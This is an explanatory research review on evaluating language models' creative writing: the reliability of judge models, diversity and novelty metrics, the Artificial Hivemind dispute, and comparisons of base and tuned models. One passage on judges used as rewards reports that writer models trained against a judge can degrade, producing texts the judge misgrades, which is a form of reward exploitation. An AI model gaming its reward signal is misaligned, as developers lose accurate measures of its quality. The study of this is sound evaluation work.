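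Its examples are more useful. One user asked for a short story about leaving school for college in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. One of the two responses had four metaphors in its first five sentences, and Surge AI's expert readers unanimously preferred the other. The automatic grader strongly preferred the overwritten one for writing quality, originality and coherence, but marked it down for verbosity and "poetic overload". The grader had detected the fault that bothered the readers, but its other criteria outweighed that fault in the overall verdict.

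### Why weak agreement hides a decline

Suppose a new model writes worse than the old one, and experts prefer the old model's text in 60% of pairs. A judge agrees with the experts 53% of the time, and its errors have nothing to do with which model wrote the text. It will choose the old model when it correctly follows the experts, and also when it wrongly departs from them on a pair that the new model should have won:

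0.6 × 0.53 + 0.4 × 0.47 = 0.506

The judge therefore reports that the old model wins 50.6% of the time, and most developers would call that a tie. In general, if experts prefer the old model in a share *p* of pairs and the judge's agreement is *a*, the judge reports

0.5 + (2*a* − 1)(*p* − 0.5)

At 53% agreement, the factor 2*a* − 1 is 0.06, so the judge's margin is 6% of the experts' margin. The table shows how many pairs a developer would need for an 80% chance of detecting the decline at the 5% significance level.

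| Judge's agreement with experts | Old model's win rate according to the judge | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 50.6% | about 54,000 |
| 58% | 51.6% | about 7,700 |
| 69% | 53.8% | about 1,400 |
| 78% | 55.6% | about 630 |
| 82% | 56.4% | about 480 |
| 100% | 60.0% | about 200 |

A good argument for judge models is that they are cheap enough for a developer to run several thousand comparisons. With that many, even a mediocre judge would eventually detect the decline if its errors did not depend on which model produced the output.

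A judge model can prefer the wrong model when its errors depend on which model wrote the output. Suppose experts compare 100 pairs of outputs and prefer the old model in 60 and the new model in 40. A judge that favors the new model's style might agree with the experts on 27 of the 60 and 26 of the 40, for an overall agreement of 53%. It would then choose the old model 27 + 14 = 41 times and report a 59% win rate for the new model, which the experts judged worse. More comparisons would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

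A judge with high agreement can also reverse the result. If it agreed on 39 of the 60 and 39 of the 40, it would have 78% agreement, matching the best judges in LitBench, and would still give the new model 60 wins. That would take a very strong bias, whereas at 53% agreement a net shift of less than one point would reverse the result.

The evidence for such a bias is mixed. The perfect scores in the study by Tutone and colleagues suggest a strong one, at least in Llama. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested whether a judge comes to favour predictable stories as its own writing becomes more predictable. They examined two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at each stage of post-training. When the judges picked the better of two stories, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point, though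 the researchers could not rule out growth of about five points on the pairs that differed most.

Post-training did make the judges more sensitive to a story's length and to the order of the two stories. A new model that writes longer stories could therefore produce the same reversal. The result is evidence against one source of bias in judges, but others remain possible, since both model families are small and old by current standards and predictability is only one aspect of style.

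### How to audit a judge

To use a judge model to look for capability loss, a developer needs to know how often it agrees with skilled readers on the quality being measured, in texts like the ones it will grade. The judge's general accuracy is a poor substitute for that agreement rate.

In the audit, the developer should report agreement between readers and the judge separately for each quality. Both might answer one question about restraint, another about originality and a third about coherence. In Surge AI's example, this would have shown that the grader detected the overwriting but combined its scores badly.

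The wording of each question also needs a check. Nik Khah and Bahreini showed each judge a story next to the same words in random order. Every judge passed when asked which was better. When asked which was "more creative", the untrained base models passed but every trained judge failed, and one preferred the scrambled version 87% of the time. A judge that fails this check shouldn't be used to grade creativity, though passing it proves very little about taste.

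The texts should come from recent models, ideally the two versions that the developer wants to compare. Agreement on human stories from Reddit did not carry over well to stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and those models are now old. With texts from both versions, the developer can calculate the judge's rate of agreement with readers separately for pairs in which readers prefer the old model and pairs in which they prefer the new one. If the judge agrees with readers less often when they prefer the old model, as in the examples above, it may be biased towards the new one.

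Each pair should go to the judge in both orders. *EnGRICH* (2026), which trains judges on critiques written by people, does this for all 2,480 LitBench pairs and averages the two results. Reporting how often the verdict changes with the order would be better still, because an average of 55% can come from a judge that keeps the same verdict but is often wrong, or from one that mostly chooses by position. Repeating the test a few times and rewording the question would expose the instability that Lu and colleagues found.

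The judge's agreement with readers should be compared with the readers' agreement with each other. When Lu and colleagues asked graduate students to pick the more creative of two examples, the students matched the dataset's labels only 73% of the time, so a judge that matched 70% of the labels on the same pairs would do about as well as a person. Suppose two readers agree on 68% of pairs and make independent errors around a shared preference. Each then matches that preference 80% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A perfect judge would agree with a single reader on only 80% of pairs, and a judge that agrees with a single reader on 56% would match the shared preference on 60%. If the readers have no shared preference, neither the judge nor a person can be accurate, and the developer should ask a narrower question or find readers with more relevant skill.

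An audit like this takes several hundred comparisons by skilled readers. According to the table, about 200 would be enough to detect a 60–40 decline without a judge. The audit saves effort only if the developer then uses the judge for many later comparisons, such as dozens of intermediate versions during training, and the judge stays accurate on them. The developer should therefore use the same version of the judge throughout and repeat part of the audit whenever the style of the models changes.

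The scoring method also has to allow comparisons over time. The Mazur story benchmark has replaced its marks out of ten with head-to-head comparisons by judge models, so a model's rating can now change when other models join the ranking, even though its stories are the same. Epoch AI stopped updating its page on the benchmark for this reason.

### When a better judge becomes the reward

A judge that passes the audit is also an attractive source of AI feedback, but training against a judge can make it less reliable. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested whether more accurate judges make better rewards. They trained a 32-billion-parameter judge to agree with 79% of the vote-based labels in LitBench and used it in place of human readers. They then trained smaller judges to imitate it, some of which answered immediately while others reasoned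 first.

The reasoning judges were more accurate than the immediate-answer judges at every size on a fixed set of human stories. But when the researchers used the judges to train story-writing models, the large judge rated the models trained with immediate-answer judges higher in seven of eight matched settings.

In the main comparison, the judges and writers all had 4 billion parameters. The writer trained with the reasoning judge reached an Elo rating of 803, then fell to 501 as training continued. That was lower than the 542 of a writer whose judge had not been specially trained to judge. The writer trained with the immediate-answer judge peaked at 961. Some partly trained versions of the reasoning judge were less accurate than the finished version but provided better rewards.

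The large judge also answers immediately, so it may have favoured writers whose judges resembled it. The researchers also trained the two kinds of small judge differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. A limited check with another judge model was inconclusive, and no people read the stories. The experiment still shows that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of texts can be a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward, probably because the writer soon produces texts unlike any in that set.

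All the judges that Raychev and colleagues tested compared two texts, and a writing model trained with one that also reasoned about them got much worse. Such judges may still be harder to exploit than those that score each text separately, as *UniCreative* (2026) argues. A developer who trains a model on an audited judge has to repeat the audit on what the trained model writes, and should have skilled readers compare some of those texts with ones the model wrote before training.

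## How are diversity and novelty measured, and do the metrics track what people notice?

Grading outputs one at a time cannot reveal repetition, so researchers measure *output diversity* by comparing many outputs with one another. They can also measure *novelty* by comparing outputs with existing text. A program can make both comparisons cheaply, but the results depend heavily on what counts as a difference and what the outputs are compared with.

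### Wording

The simplest metrics count shared strings of words. An *n-gram* is a run of *n* consecutive words, so "the old lighthouse" is a 3-gram. *Distinct-n* is the number of different n-grams in a set of outputs divided by the total number of n-grams, so a set with no repetition scores 1. *Self-BLEU* uses a formula from machine translation to measure how many of each output's n-grams also occur in the others. A high score means low diversity. The *compression ratio* is a text collection's original size divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip. Repetitive text shrinks more, so its ratio is higher.

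None of these metrics can recognise when different words express the same idea. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) gives two sets of replies to someone who missed the first 20 minutes of something. One set includes "Nothing, really", "You won't believe what happened!" and "Why do you even care?" The other has five ways of saying that not much happened. Distinct-1, the share of words that are different, is 0.88 for the varied set (22 of 25) and 0.80 for the monotonous set (16 of 20). Most readers would see a much bigger difference.

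Length also distorts distinct-n, because common words recur more often in a longer text. A new model that writes longer stories can therefore seem to have lost variety when it hasn't. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gives a corrected version, which divides the number of different n-grams by

*V* · (1 − ((*V* − 1)/*V*)^*G*)

*G* is the total number of n-grams in the outputs, and *V* is the number of possible n-grams. The formula gives the expected number of different n-grams in *G* random draws if all were equally likely. Real words are far from equally likely, so the correction can be very weak. For ten stories of 500 words and a vocabulary of 50,000, it changes distinct-1 by about 5% and distinct-2 by about one part in a million. Cutting all outputs to the same length before counting is safer, although it discards the endings of the longer ones.

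### Kinds of answer

Another approach is to group a model's outputs by kind, such as stories by plot, and measure how evenly they are spread across the groups. If two models each write ten stories and both sets contain four plots, one model can still spread its stories more evenly across those plots than the other.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Stories with each plot | 7, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 2, 2 |
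| Number of plots | 4 | 4 |
| Chance that two draws match | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Effective number of plots | 2.6 | 3.9 |

A simple count of plots makes the models look identical, but two stories from model A are twice as likely to share a plot as two from the other model. The chance of a match is the sum of the squared shares of the plots, which for model A is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. This assumes that the first story is put back before the second is drawn. The effective number of plots is the exponential of the entropy, exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*), where *p* is the share of each plot. It is the number of equally common plots that would be just as varied.

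The count becomes more useful over many prompts. If the shares in the table are the models' true rates, a new set of ten stories would contain all four plots 25% of the time for model A and 74% of the time for model B. The average number of plots per set would be about 3.0 for model A and 3.7 for model B.

Counting different answers requires a rule for when two answers are of the same kind. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names therefore count as the same. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. On the other 100, the classifier matched their labels 79% of the time according to the main text and 71% according to the appendix.

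The benchmark's main metric, distinct*ₖ*, is the number of different kinds among *k* answers to the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues collected ten answers to each of 1,100 prompts from each of 20 tuned models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 kinds and GPT-4o averaged 2.88. Larger models in a family often gave less varied answers. Google's Gemma 2 averaged 5.66 kinds with 2 billion parameters and 3.03 with 27 billion. Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the prompts, and their answers were more varied than those of most of the models, even though they all worked or studied at one university. These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

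Classifier errors can inflate such scores. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none match. If the classifier wrongly separated one in five equivalent pairs, and its errors were independent, a model that gave the same answer ten times would average about two kinds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored less than that, so the classifier must make errors less often on near-identical answers, but some of the variety in the lowest scores may come from those errors.

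### Distance in meaning

Researchers can use *embeddings* to avoid sorting answers into kinds. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists and is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. The usual diversity metric is the average distance between all pairs of outputs. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) defines this distance as one minus the cosine similarity, divided by two so that it runs from 0 to 1.

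The *Vendi score* turns the same similarities into an effective number of different outputs. The calculation puts the similarities between all *n* outputs in a table, divides each entry by *n* and finds the table's eigenvalues, which add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy. If stories with the same plot had a similarity of 1 and all others had 0, the nonzero eigenvalues would equal each plot's share of the stories, and the scores for models A and B would again be 2.6 and 3.9.

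Different answers to the same prompt are never that far apart, because they share a topic and often a format. If different plots have a similarity of 0.7, a realistic figure, the two scores drop to 1.7 and 2.2. A Vendi score of 2.2 therefore doesn't mean that a model has only two ideas. The score is useful for comparing two sets of outputs if the prompts, number of outputs and embedding model are the same.

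### Recurring names and settings

Users tend to notice repetition through particular details, which researchers can count. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, sent five plain requests, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small OLMo model from the Allen Institute for AI, which produced 20,000 stories in total. They extracted the characters' names, settings and professions, then used a statistical procedure to identify the 11 most widespread words. At least one of these words appears in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appears in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%.

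Hamilton and Mimno picked the words because they were common in these stories, so a high figure was to be expected and needs to be compared with human fiction. They report that the 11 words together occur about 82 times per million words in 2,700 contemporary novels. At that rate, a passage of 640 words, the average length of the models' stories, would contain 0.05 of these words on average. At most about 5% of such passages would contain any of them, compared with 88.3% of the models' stories.

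The models did not simply copy the frequencies in their training data. In OLMo 3's public training data, the 11 words appear in 3.0% of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of those used for preference training and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training favours the safest stories, but they did not test this.

A list like this gives a developer a concrete check, but a model can pass it without becoming more varied. If a developer suppressed the 11 words, the count would drop to zero even if every story still featured a solitary craftsman with a secret, so each new model needs a new list.

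### Overlap with existing text

Novelty metrics compare an output with text from elsewhere. The *Creativity Index* searches a large collection of web pages for a text's n-grams. For each of several minimum lengths, it estimates the share of the text's words that belong to n-grams of at least that length not found on those pages, then averages the shares. For the plots described earlier, Lu and colleagues found an average of 0.72 for those by people and 0.53 for those by language models. The standard deviation was 0.06 in both groups, so the two groups' scores barely overlapped.

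The index may have detected authorship in this test, because the creativity labels depended only on who wrote each text. Lu and colleagues also applied it to unusual and conventional solutions to practical problems, after rephrasing them all in a consistent style, and the averages were 0.76 and 0.75. The index seems to measure original wording, which matters in fiction, but not original ideas. Changing the range of n-gram lengths it uses can also double the gap between two texts' scores.

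Two other metrics did worse. *Perplexity*, which measures how improbable a text's words are under a language model, was slightly higher for the models' plots than for the human ones, and the two distributions overlapped heavily. The other metric counts common grammatical patterns. At least one appeared in 96.7% of the models' plots and 77.3% of the human plots, but among solutions to practical problems, the unusual ones contained more of these patterns than the conventional ones.

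### Do people notice the same differences?

Tevet and Berant tested diversity metrics on sets of responses whose variety they had controlled. Crowd-workers wrote five responses with content as different as possible, then chose one and rephrased it five times. The researchers collected 200 sets for each of three tasks and measured how well each metric separated the varied sets from the rephrased ones. Ten other people rated each set for diversity. The table shows each method's accuracy at its best cut-off, where guessing would give 50%.

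| | Story endings | Replies to comments | Completions of three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 77% | 67% | 68% |
| Sentence embeddings | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Human ratings | 95% | 81% | 89% |

Embeddings did much better than n-grams and nearly matched people on one task. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) found a similar ranking with newer models. Embedding diversity correlated with human annotations at 0.43 to 0.82, depending on the task, while compression correlated at 0.06 to 0.73. NoveltyBench's count of different kinds of response did worse than embeddings in seven of eight comparisons, and its lowest correlation was 0.13. NoveltyBench's definition of difference is closer to what users care about, but the classifier that applies it was trained on 1,000 pairs and may not be reliable on other tasks.

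Simple metrics sometimes track what people notice. In *Avoidance Decoding for Diverse Multi-Branch Story Generation* (2025), word overlap and embedding similarity both correlated strongly with human ratings of branching stories. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) suggests one reason results vary so much. Its judge models, embeddings and n-grams mostly agreed on which generation methods produced more novel or diverse outputs, but agreed much less on which of ten responses to the same prompt was the most novel. These metrics are therefore better suited to comparing two versions of a model over hundreds of prompts than to finding one original story.

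Even an average over many outputs can fail to predict what people will find original on another task. *CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) used a test in which models list ten words with meanings as different as possible, scored by the average distance between the words' embeddings. Two ways of altering small models raised their average scores to almost the same level, the 94.1st and 93.9th percentiles of human scores. But when 720 people rated the models' answers on two more open-ended tasks, such as thinking of new uses for a brick, only one of the two methods reliably improved the originality ratings, and it also made the suggested uses less useful.

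Human ratings have limits as a standard too. In Tevet and Berant's pilot studies, people struggled to judge the diversity of more than ten responses at once. They also gave low diversity ratings to varied sets of low-quality responses. A person may notice the repetition in five stories about lighthouse keepers, but nobody can reliably judge the variety of 500 stories by reading them once. Metrics are most useful for large collections, where it is also hardest to check directly how well they match human judgment.

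### Temperature, nonsense and quality

A model's *temperature* controls how often it picks less likely words. When Tevet and Berant varied temperature from 0.2 to 1.2, it correlated more strongly with distinct-n (0.76 to 0.91) than with human ratings of diversity (0.69 to 0.81). They concluded that temperature mostly changes wording rather than content. A comparison of two versions of a model therefore needs to use the same temperature for both, and preferably to repeat the test at several temperatures, because one setting can affect two models differently.

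High temperatures also produce nonsense, which most metrics count as variety. In one example, a small model had to finish a story about a fire next door. At a temperature of 0.25, four of its five endings were "It was a fire." At 1.1, one ending was "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was." That ending raises the set's distinct-n because it is unlike the others. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) argues that a reliable metric should give no credit for nonsense or shuffled words.

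People tend to make the opposite error. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), three evaluators rated sets of five stories from models trained in different ways. One method's stories averaged 1.8 out of 5 for quality and 2.95 for diversity. That diversity rating was lower, relative to the other methods, than the automatic metric had suggested. The paper attributes this to people's reluctance to call bad stories diverse, however different they are.

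*Quality-adjusted diversity* counts only the differences between outputs that are good enough to use. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) divides the number of valid outputs with different meanings by the total number of outputs. If ten outputs contain six ideas and two of these are nonsense, the score is 0.4. NoveltyBench uses a more detailed formula:

utility = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*^*k*) · Σ *p*^(*i* − 1) · *n*ᵢ · *u*ᵢ

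For the *i*-th of *k* answers, *u*ᵢ is the answer's quality from 1 to 10, and *n*ᵢ is 1 if it is a new kind of answer and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. Later answers count for less because the constant *p*, which Zhang and colleagues set at 0.8, is the chance that the user asks for another answer. A model would score 2.24 for giving the same perfect answer ten times and 10 for giving ten different perfect answers.

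The adjustment can greatly change how models rank. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, had the most varied answers of the 20 models, with 6.74 kinds per ten answers. But it ranked fifteenth on utility, at 2.81. Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters gave fewer kinds of answers but had the highest utility, at 4.63.

NoveltyBench gets its quality scores from a reward model, so any bias in that model also affects the benchmark's utility score, which combines quality and variety. The combined score can also hide a loss of variety, because better answers can make up for fewer kinds of answers. A developer looking for such a loss should also report quality and variety separately.

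### The "Artificial Hivemind" dispute

The best-known claim about lost variety comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and selected 100 for detailed tests. More than 70 models answered those 100 requests, and the main results cover 25 of the models, with 50 answers per model to each request. They measured how similar the answers were using the cosine similarity between their embeddings.

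Jiang and colleagues reported that answers to the same request were similar, whether they came from one model or from different models. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a request was above 0.8, while random pairs of answers to different requests had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. Between different models, average similarities were 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

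For their main example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They report that the 1,250 answers formed only two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues challenged both the illustration and the baseline. They asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time and 11 other topics, and reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models. The original illustration had reduced each embedding to two dimensions, which captured only 25% to 41% of the variation between answers in the new data. On the full embeddings of the new answers, three clustering methods each found more than two groups for every topic.

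A language model then labelled what each answer compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the new answers, compared with 90.2% of the answers from the original models. Weavers appeared in 13.6% of the new answers, and weaving in 3.3% of the original ones. The remaining answers used many less common images, such as thieves, fires and trains. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics, so it was a favourable example for the original claim.

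This refutes the claim that the answers form two clusters, but it does little to show that the models give varied answers. Of the 750 new answers, 132 listed several metaphors. Among the 617 that used one metaphor, rivers appeared in 85.1%, and the effective number of images was 1.86. Two of these answers picked at random would both use a river about 72% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated and dispute only how the concentration was described.

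Their criticism of the baseline, which compares answers to unrelated requests, is more important. Two such answers share no topic, format or vocabulary, so almost any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar. Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a stricter comparison, between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They found such pairs by clustering the embeddings and, separately, by having a language model label the ideas.

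| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same request, different clusters | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same request, different labelled ideas | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, all pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* | not reported | 61% |

Jiang and colleagues measured the 61% using a sampling method meant to increase variety, and the figure for ordinary sampling is at least as high. Pairs of the models' answers therefore scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a residual effect that survives their stricter test.

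The stricter baseline assumes a writer who never has the same idea twice, but people repeat ideas too. Scores above it show that models repeat ideas, but not that they do so more than people. The baseline also comes from models' answers, so a style the models share could have raised it. Comparing models with people would require human answers to the same requests, which neither paper includes. A preference for rivers might even reflect human writing, which has used the image since ancient times.

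An average similarity reveals little, as models A and B from the earlier example show. If stories with the same plot were identical and different plots had a similarity of 0.7, model A would average 0.84 and model B 0.75. Model B spreads its stories almost evenly over four plots, yet its average is only slightly below the threshold that *Artificial Hivemind* treats as a sign of collapse.

The similarity measurements themselves hold up, as Schaeffer and colleagues got an average similarity of 0.805 within their own models, in line with the original result. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* is also more cautious, describing "two visually prominent regions" in the picture and calling the unrelated pairs a reference for the scale, "not a matched baseline". The evidence supports heavy repetition on some requests but does not establish that models' responses are generally less varied than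 people's.

### Choosing the comparison

A different reference can make models look more varied than people. In *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) gave 18 recent models 112 everyday writing tasks, such as emails and social media posts, and collected up to ten outputs per task. They measured vocabulary with MTLD, roughly the number of words before a text becomes repetitive. Every model scored higher than human writing in all four types of text. For email, the models ranged from 107.3 to 149.8, and the human average was 101.5.

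The human texts were old Enron emails, tweets, blog posts and Discord messages, and none were written in response to the benchmark's tasks. Many were also very short, which may have affected their scores. More importantly, MTLD measures variety within one text, so a model can use a rich vocabulary and still write almost the same email every time. Mistral Large ranked in the middle for vocabulary, but on average about 92% of its outputs for a task began with the same five words, compared with about 54% for a typical model. Some of this repetition is appropriate, since emails to Carol should greet her by name, but removing greetings and headings hardly changed Mistral Large's score.

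*SlopBench* compared the vocabulary of single texts with that of unmatched human writing, while *Artificial Hivemind* compared the meaning of repeated answers with that of unrelated answers, so their results do not contradict each other. Neither comparison can show whether a model has lost variety, because neither includes an earlier version of the model.

To measure erosion, it is best to compare the new version with the old one, using the same prompts, sampling settings and number of outputs. Similarity caused by answering the same prompt then affects both versions about equally. The choice of metric still matters. If model B were the old version and model A the new one, the average similarity would rise from 0.75 to 0.84, which looks minor, but the chance that two stories share a plot would double from 26% to 52%. A developer should therefore sort at least some of the outputs into kinds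 and report the share of the most common one.

Judging whether either version is too narrow still requires a human reference, which is becoming harder to obtain. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd-workers but did not use the results, because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers. Older Reddit threads like those in LitBench contain many human stories for the same prompt, some written before chatbots were common. But the writers could read each other's stories and avoid repeating them, so the stories may be more varied than those people write independently.

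## What do comparisons of a base model with its tuned version show?

Comparing a base model with its tuned version is the cleanest way to measure erosion, because the two differ only in post-training, whereas two releases from the same company may also differ in size and pretraining data. It takes more care than comparing two chatbots, because a base model isn't trained to answer questions.

### How to run the comparison fairly

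The base model needs a prompt it can continue. After "Write a metaphor about time", it may write more exercises of the same kind, whereas after "Here is a metaphor about time: Time is", it has to supply a metaphor. Testers can include a few examples in the prompt, but the examples influence the answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) left examples out for that reason and gave both models the same plain prompt. The base models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical replies, but still solved hard problems given enough attempts.

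Both models should use the same temperature and the same *top-p*, a setting that limits each choice to the most likely next words, such as those that together make up 95% of the probability. Matched settings can still bias the comparison. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used a temperature of 0.6 for every model, although the recommended value for their base model is 1.0. The lower temperature narrows the base model's answers, so it probably made the measured loss somewhat too small.

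A tuned model normally receives its prompt inside a *chat template*, a set of fixed markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) cites a finding by Yun and colleagues (2025) that structured templates can by themselves reduce the variety of a model's output. A tester should therefore run the tuned model with and without its template. If the variety returns without the template, the template was suppressing it and the model hasn't lost the ability.

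The number of samples per prompt also matters. If 5% of a model's stories are of a certain kind, a sample of 16 stories has only a 56% chance of including one, while a sample of 100 has a 99% chance. Finally, base models produce more failed answers, which most metrics count as variety. The tester should report variety both for all outputs and for those that pass a quality check.

### RLHF compared with supervised fine-tuning

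The best-known early result compares two stages of post-training and leaves out the base model. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on example summaries of Reddit posts, then applied RLHF with about 64,000 human comparisons. Each version wrote 16 summaries for each of 500 posts.

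The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much less varied in wording and in embedding distance. A third metric, based on how often summaries contradict or imply each other, showed no meaningful difference. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike, which suggests that RLHF gave the model a somewhat uniform style across posts. The reward model alone doesn't explain this similarity. When Kirk and colleagues used it only to pick the best of 16 summaries by the supervised model, variety across posts stayed about the same or rose on the first two metrics.

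However, initial tests on general instructions showed no meaningful difference between the models, perhaps because the metrics work poorly on long answers. A stronger KL penalty reduced variety further, although under the sharpening formula it should preserve more of the starting model's variety. Kirk and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* adds that supervised and reward-based training affect variety differently, depending on whether one measures the model's next-token predictions or its finished outputs.

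### Random numbers, games and poems

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the base Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, to four tuned versions. Meta made one, and the other three came from an open project called Tulu. The first Tulu version had only supervised fine-tuning. The second also had direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The third had both, plus reinforcement learning.

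West and Potts asked each model to pick a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers from each. The tuned models' answers were roughly ten or more times further from an even spread than the base models' answers, and Meta's tuned version picked 7 most of the time. The base models also picked 7 more often than any other number, so tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing preference.

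When the models had to write ten random numbers in a row, three of the four larger tuned models came closer to an even spread than their base model because they avoided repeats. The base models most often repeated three numbers, as a random process does. The tuned models most often repeated none, which would happen in only about one in 650 random sequences. A metric that measured only how often each number appeared would have counted this failure as an improvement.

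The models then played two games in which a predictable player loses. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent was a program that had access to the model's probabilities and played the move that beats the model's most likely one. In hide-and-seek, the program searched whichever of seven hiding places the model was most likely to choose. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

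| | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 0 | 71 | 71 |
| Base model | −22 | −15 | 34 | 51 |
| Tulu, supervised only | −25 | −21 | −18 | 6 |
| Tulu, with DPO | −35 | −34 | −50 | −30 |
| Tulu, all stages | −40 | −34 | −55 | −34 |
| Meta's tuned version | −37 | −50 | −13 | −38 |

The base model did best in all four columns. Supervised fine-tuning reduced performance slightly in rock-paper-scissors and a lot in hide-and-seek, and adding DPO reduced it further in both games. Models with higher scores on a popular benchmark leaderboard tended to do worse at these tasks, so a developer relying on the leaderboard could have mistaken the decline for progress. However, all the prompts were plain requests, so the tests measure only default behaviour.

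For the poetry test, the 70-billion-parameter base model and two of its tuned versions each wrote five four-line poems on each of four subjects. Crowd-workers made 720 comparisons, judging originality, pleasantness and overall preference separately. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four subjects, but never the most pleasant. If the three models were equally original, the base model would come first in originality on all four subjects about 1% of the time.

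The contest picked the single best poem of 15, though, which favours a model whose quality varies a lot. The base model's poems had a median rank of 10.5 out of 15 for preference, so the typical one was not popular. Crowd-workers may also have rewarded poems just for being unusual, such as the base model's winning poem about coffee, which mentions adenosine and receptors.

The ratings suggest why preference training might fail to protect originality. Across the poems, preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. Training a model on these raters' preferences would therefore reward pleasantness somewhat, but not originality.

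### Where the loss happens

OLMo 3 suits this kind of study unusually well because its developer released a copy of the model after every stage of post-training. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 copies, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks ranging from coding to fiction.

The copies belong to three lines. The Think line was first trained on about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other reasoning models, then with DPO, and then with reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The Instruct line went through the same three stages with broader data, including text from several GPT models. The RL-Zero line went through only reinforcement learning. The table shows how much each stage changed the average embedding distance between 16 answers to the same prompt, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

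| | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 | none |
| DPO | −4 | −23 | none |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 | −7 |
| Variety left | 38% | 34% | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think line's loss of variety happened during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, which doesn't fit the common view that RLHF and similar methods are the main cause. The Instruct line started from the Think model after supervised fine-tuning, when most of the variety was already gone, and training on broader data restored some of it. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data matter at least as much as the method. This conclusion is reasonable but unproven, because the two lines differ in several ways at once.

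RL-Zero's 93% may be high only because the training had little effect. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the RL-Zero models got 50% to 61% right at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model.

Stories became much less varied in content after tuning. Among 16 stories for the same prompt, the effective number of different ones fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for both finished models. But the Think line's wording became more varied, with its length-corrected distinct-n score for stories rising from 0.23 to 0.80. A developer who tracked only wording would have reported a large gain in variety.

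A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Even allowing for a judge's bias towards polished prose, most of the base model's stories were probably worse. Some of the base model's variety may therefore have come from bad stories. The study did not filter the fiction by quality, so its results don't show how much.

On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the narrowing remained when they counted only correct answers. The share was 83% on a test of following instructions, 57% to 64% on maths, 38% on one coding benchmark and under 10% on another. On that last benchmark, nearly all the lost variety was in wrong answers, so little of value was lost.

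Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first, to test whether the reasoning format was causing the sameness. Accuracy fell on the harder tasks, but variety hardly changed. The variety of stories rose by 0.05, whereas training had lowered it by 0.34 on the same scale.

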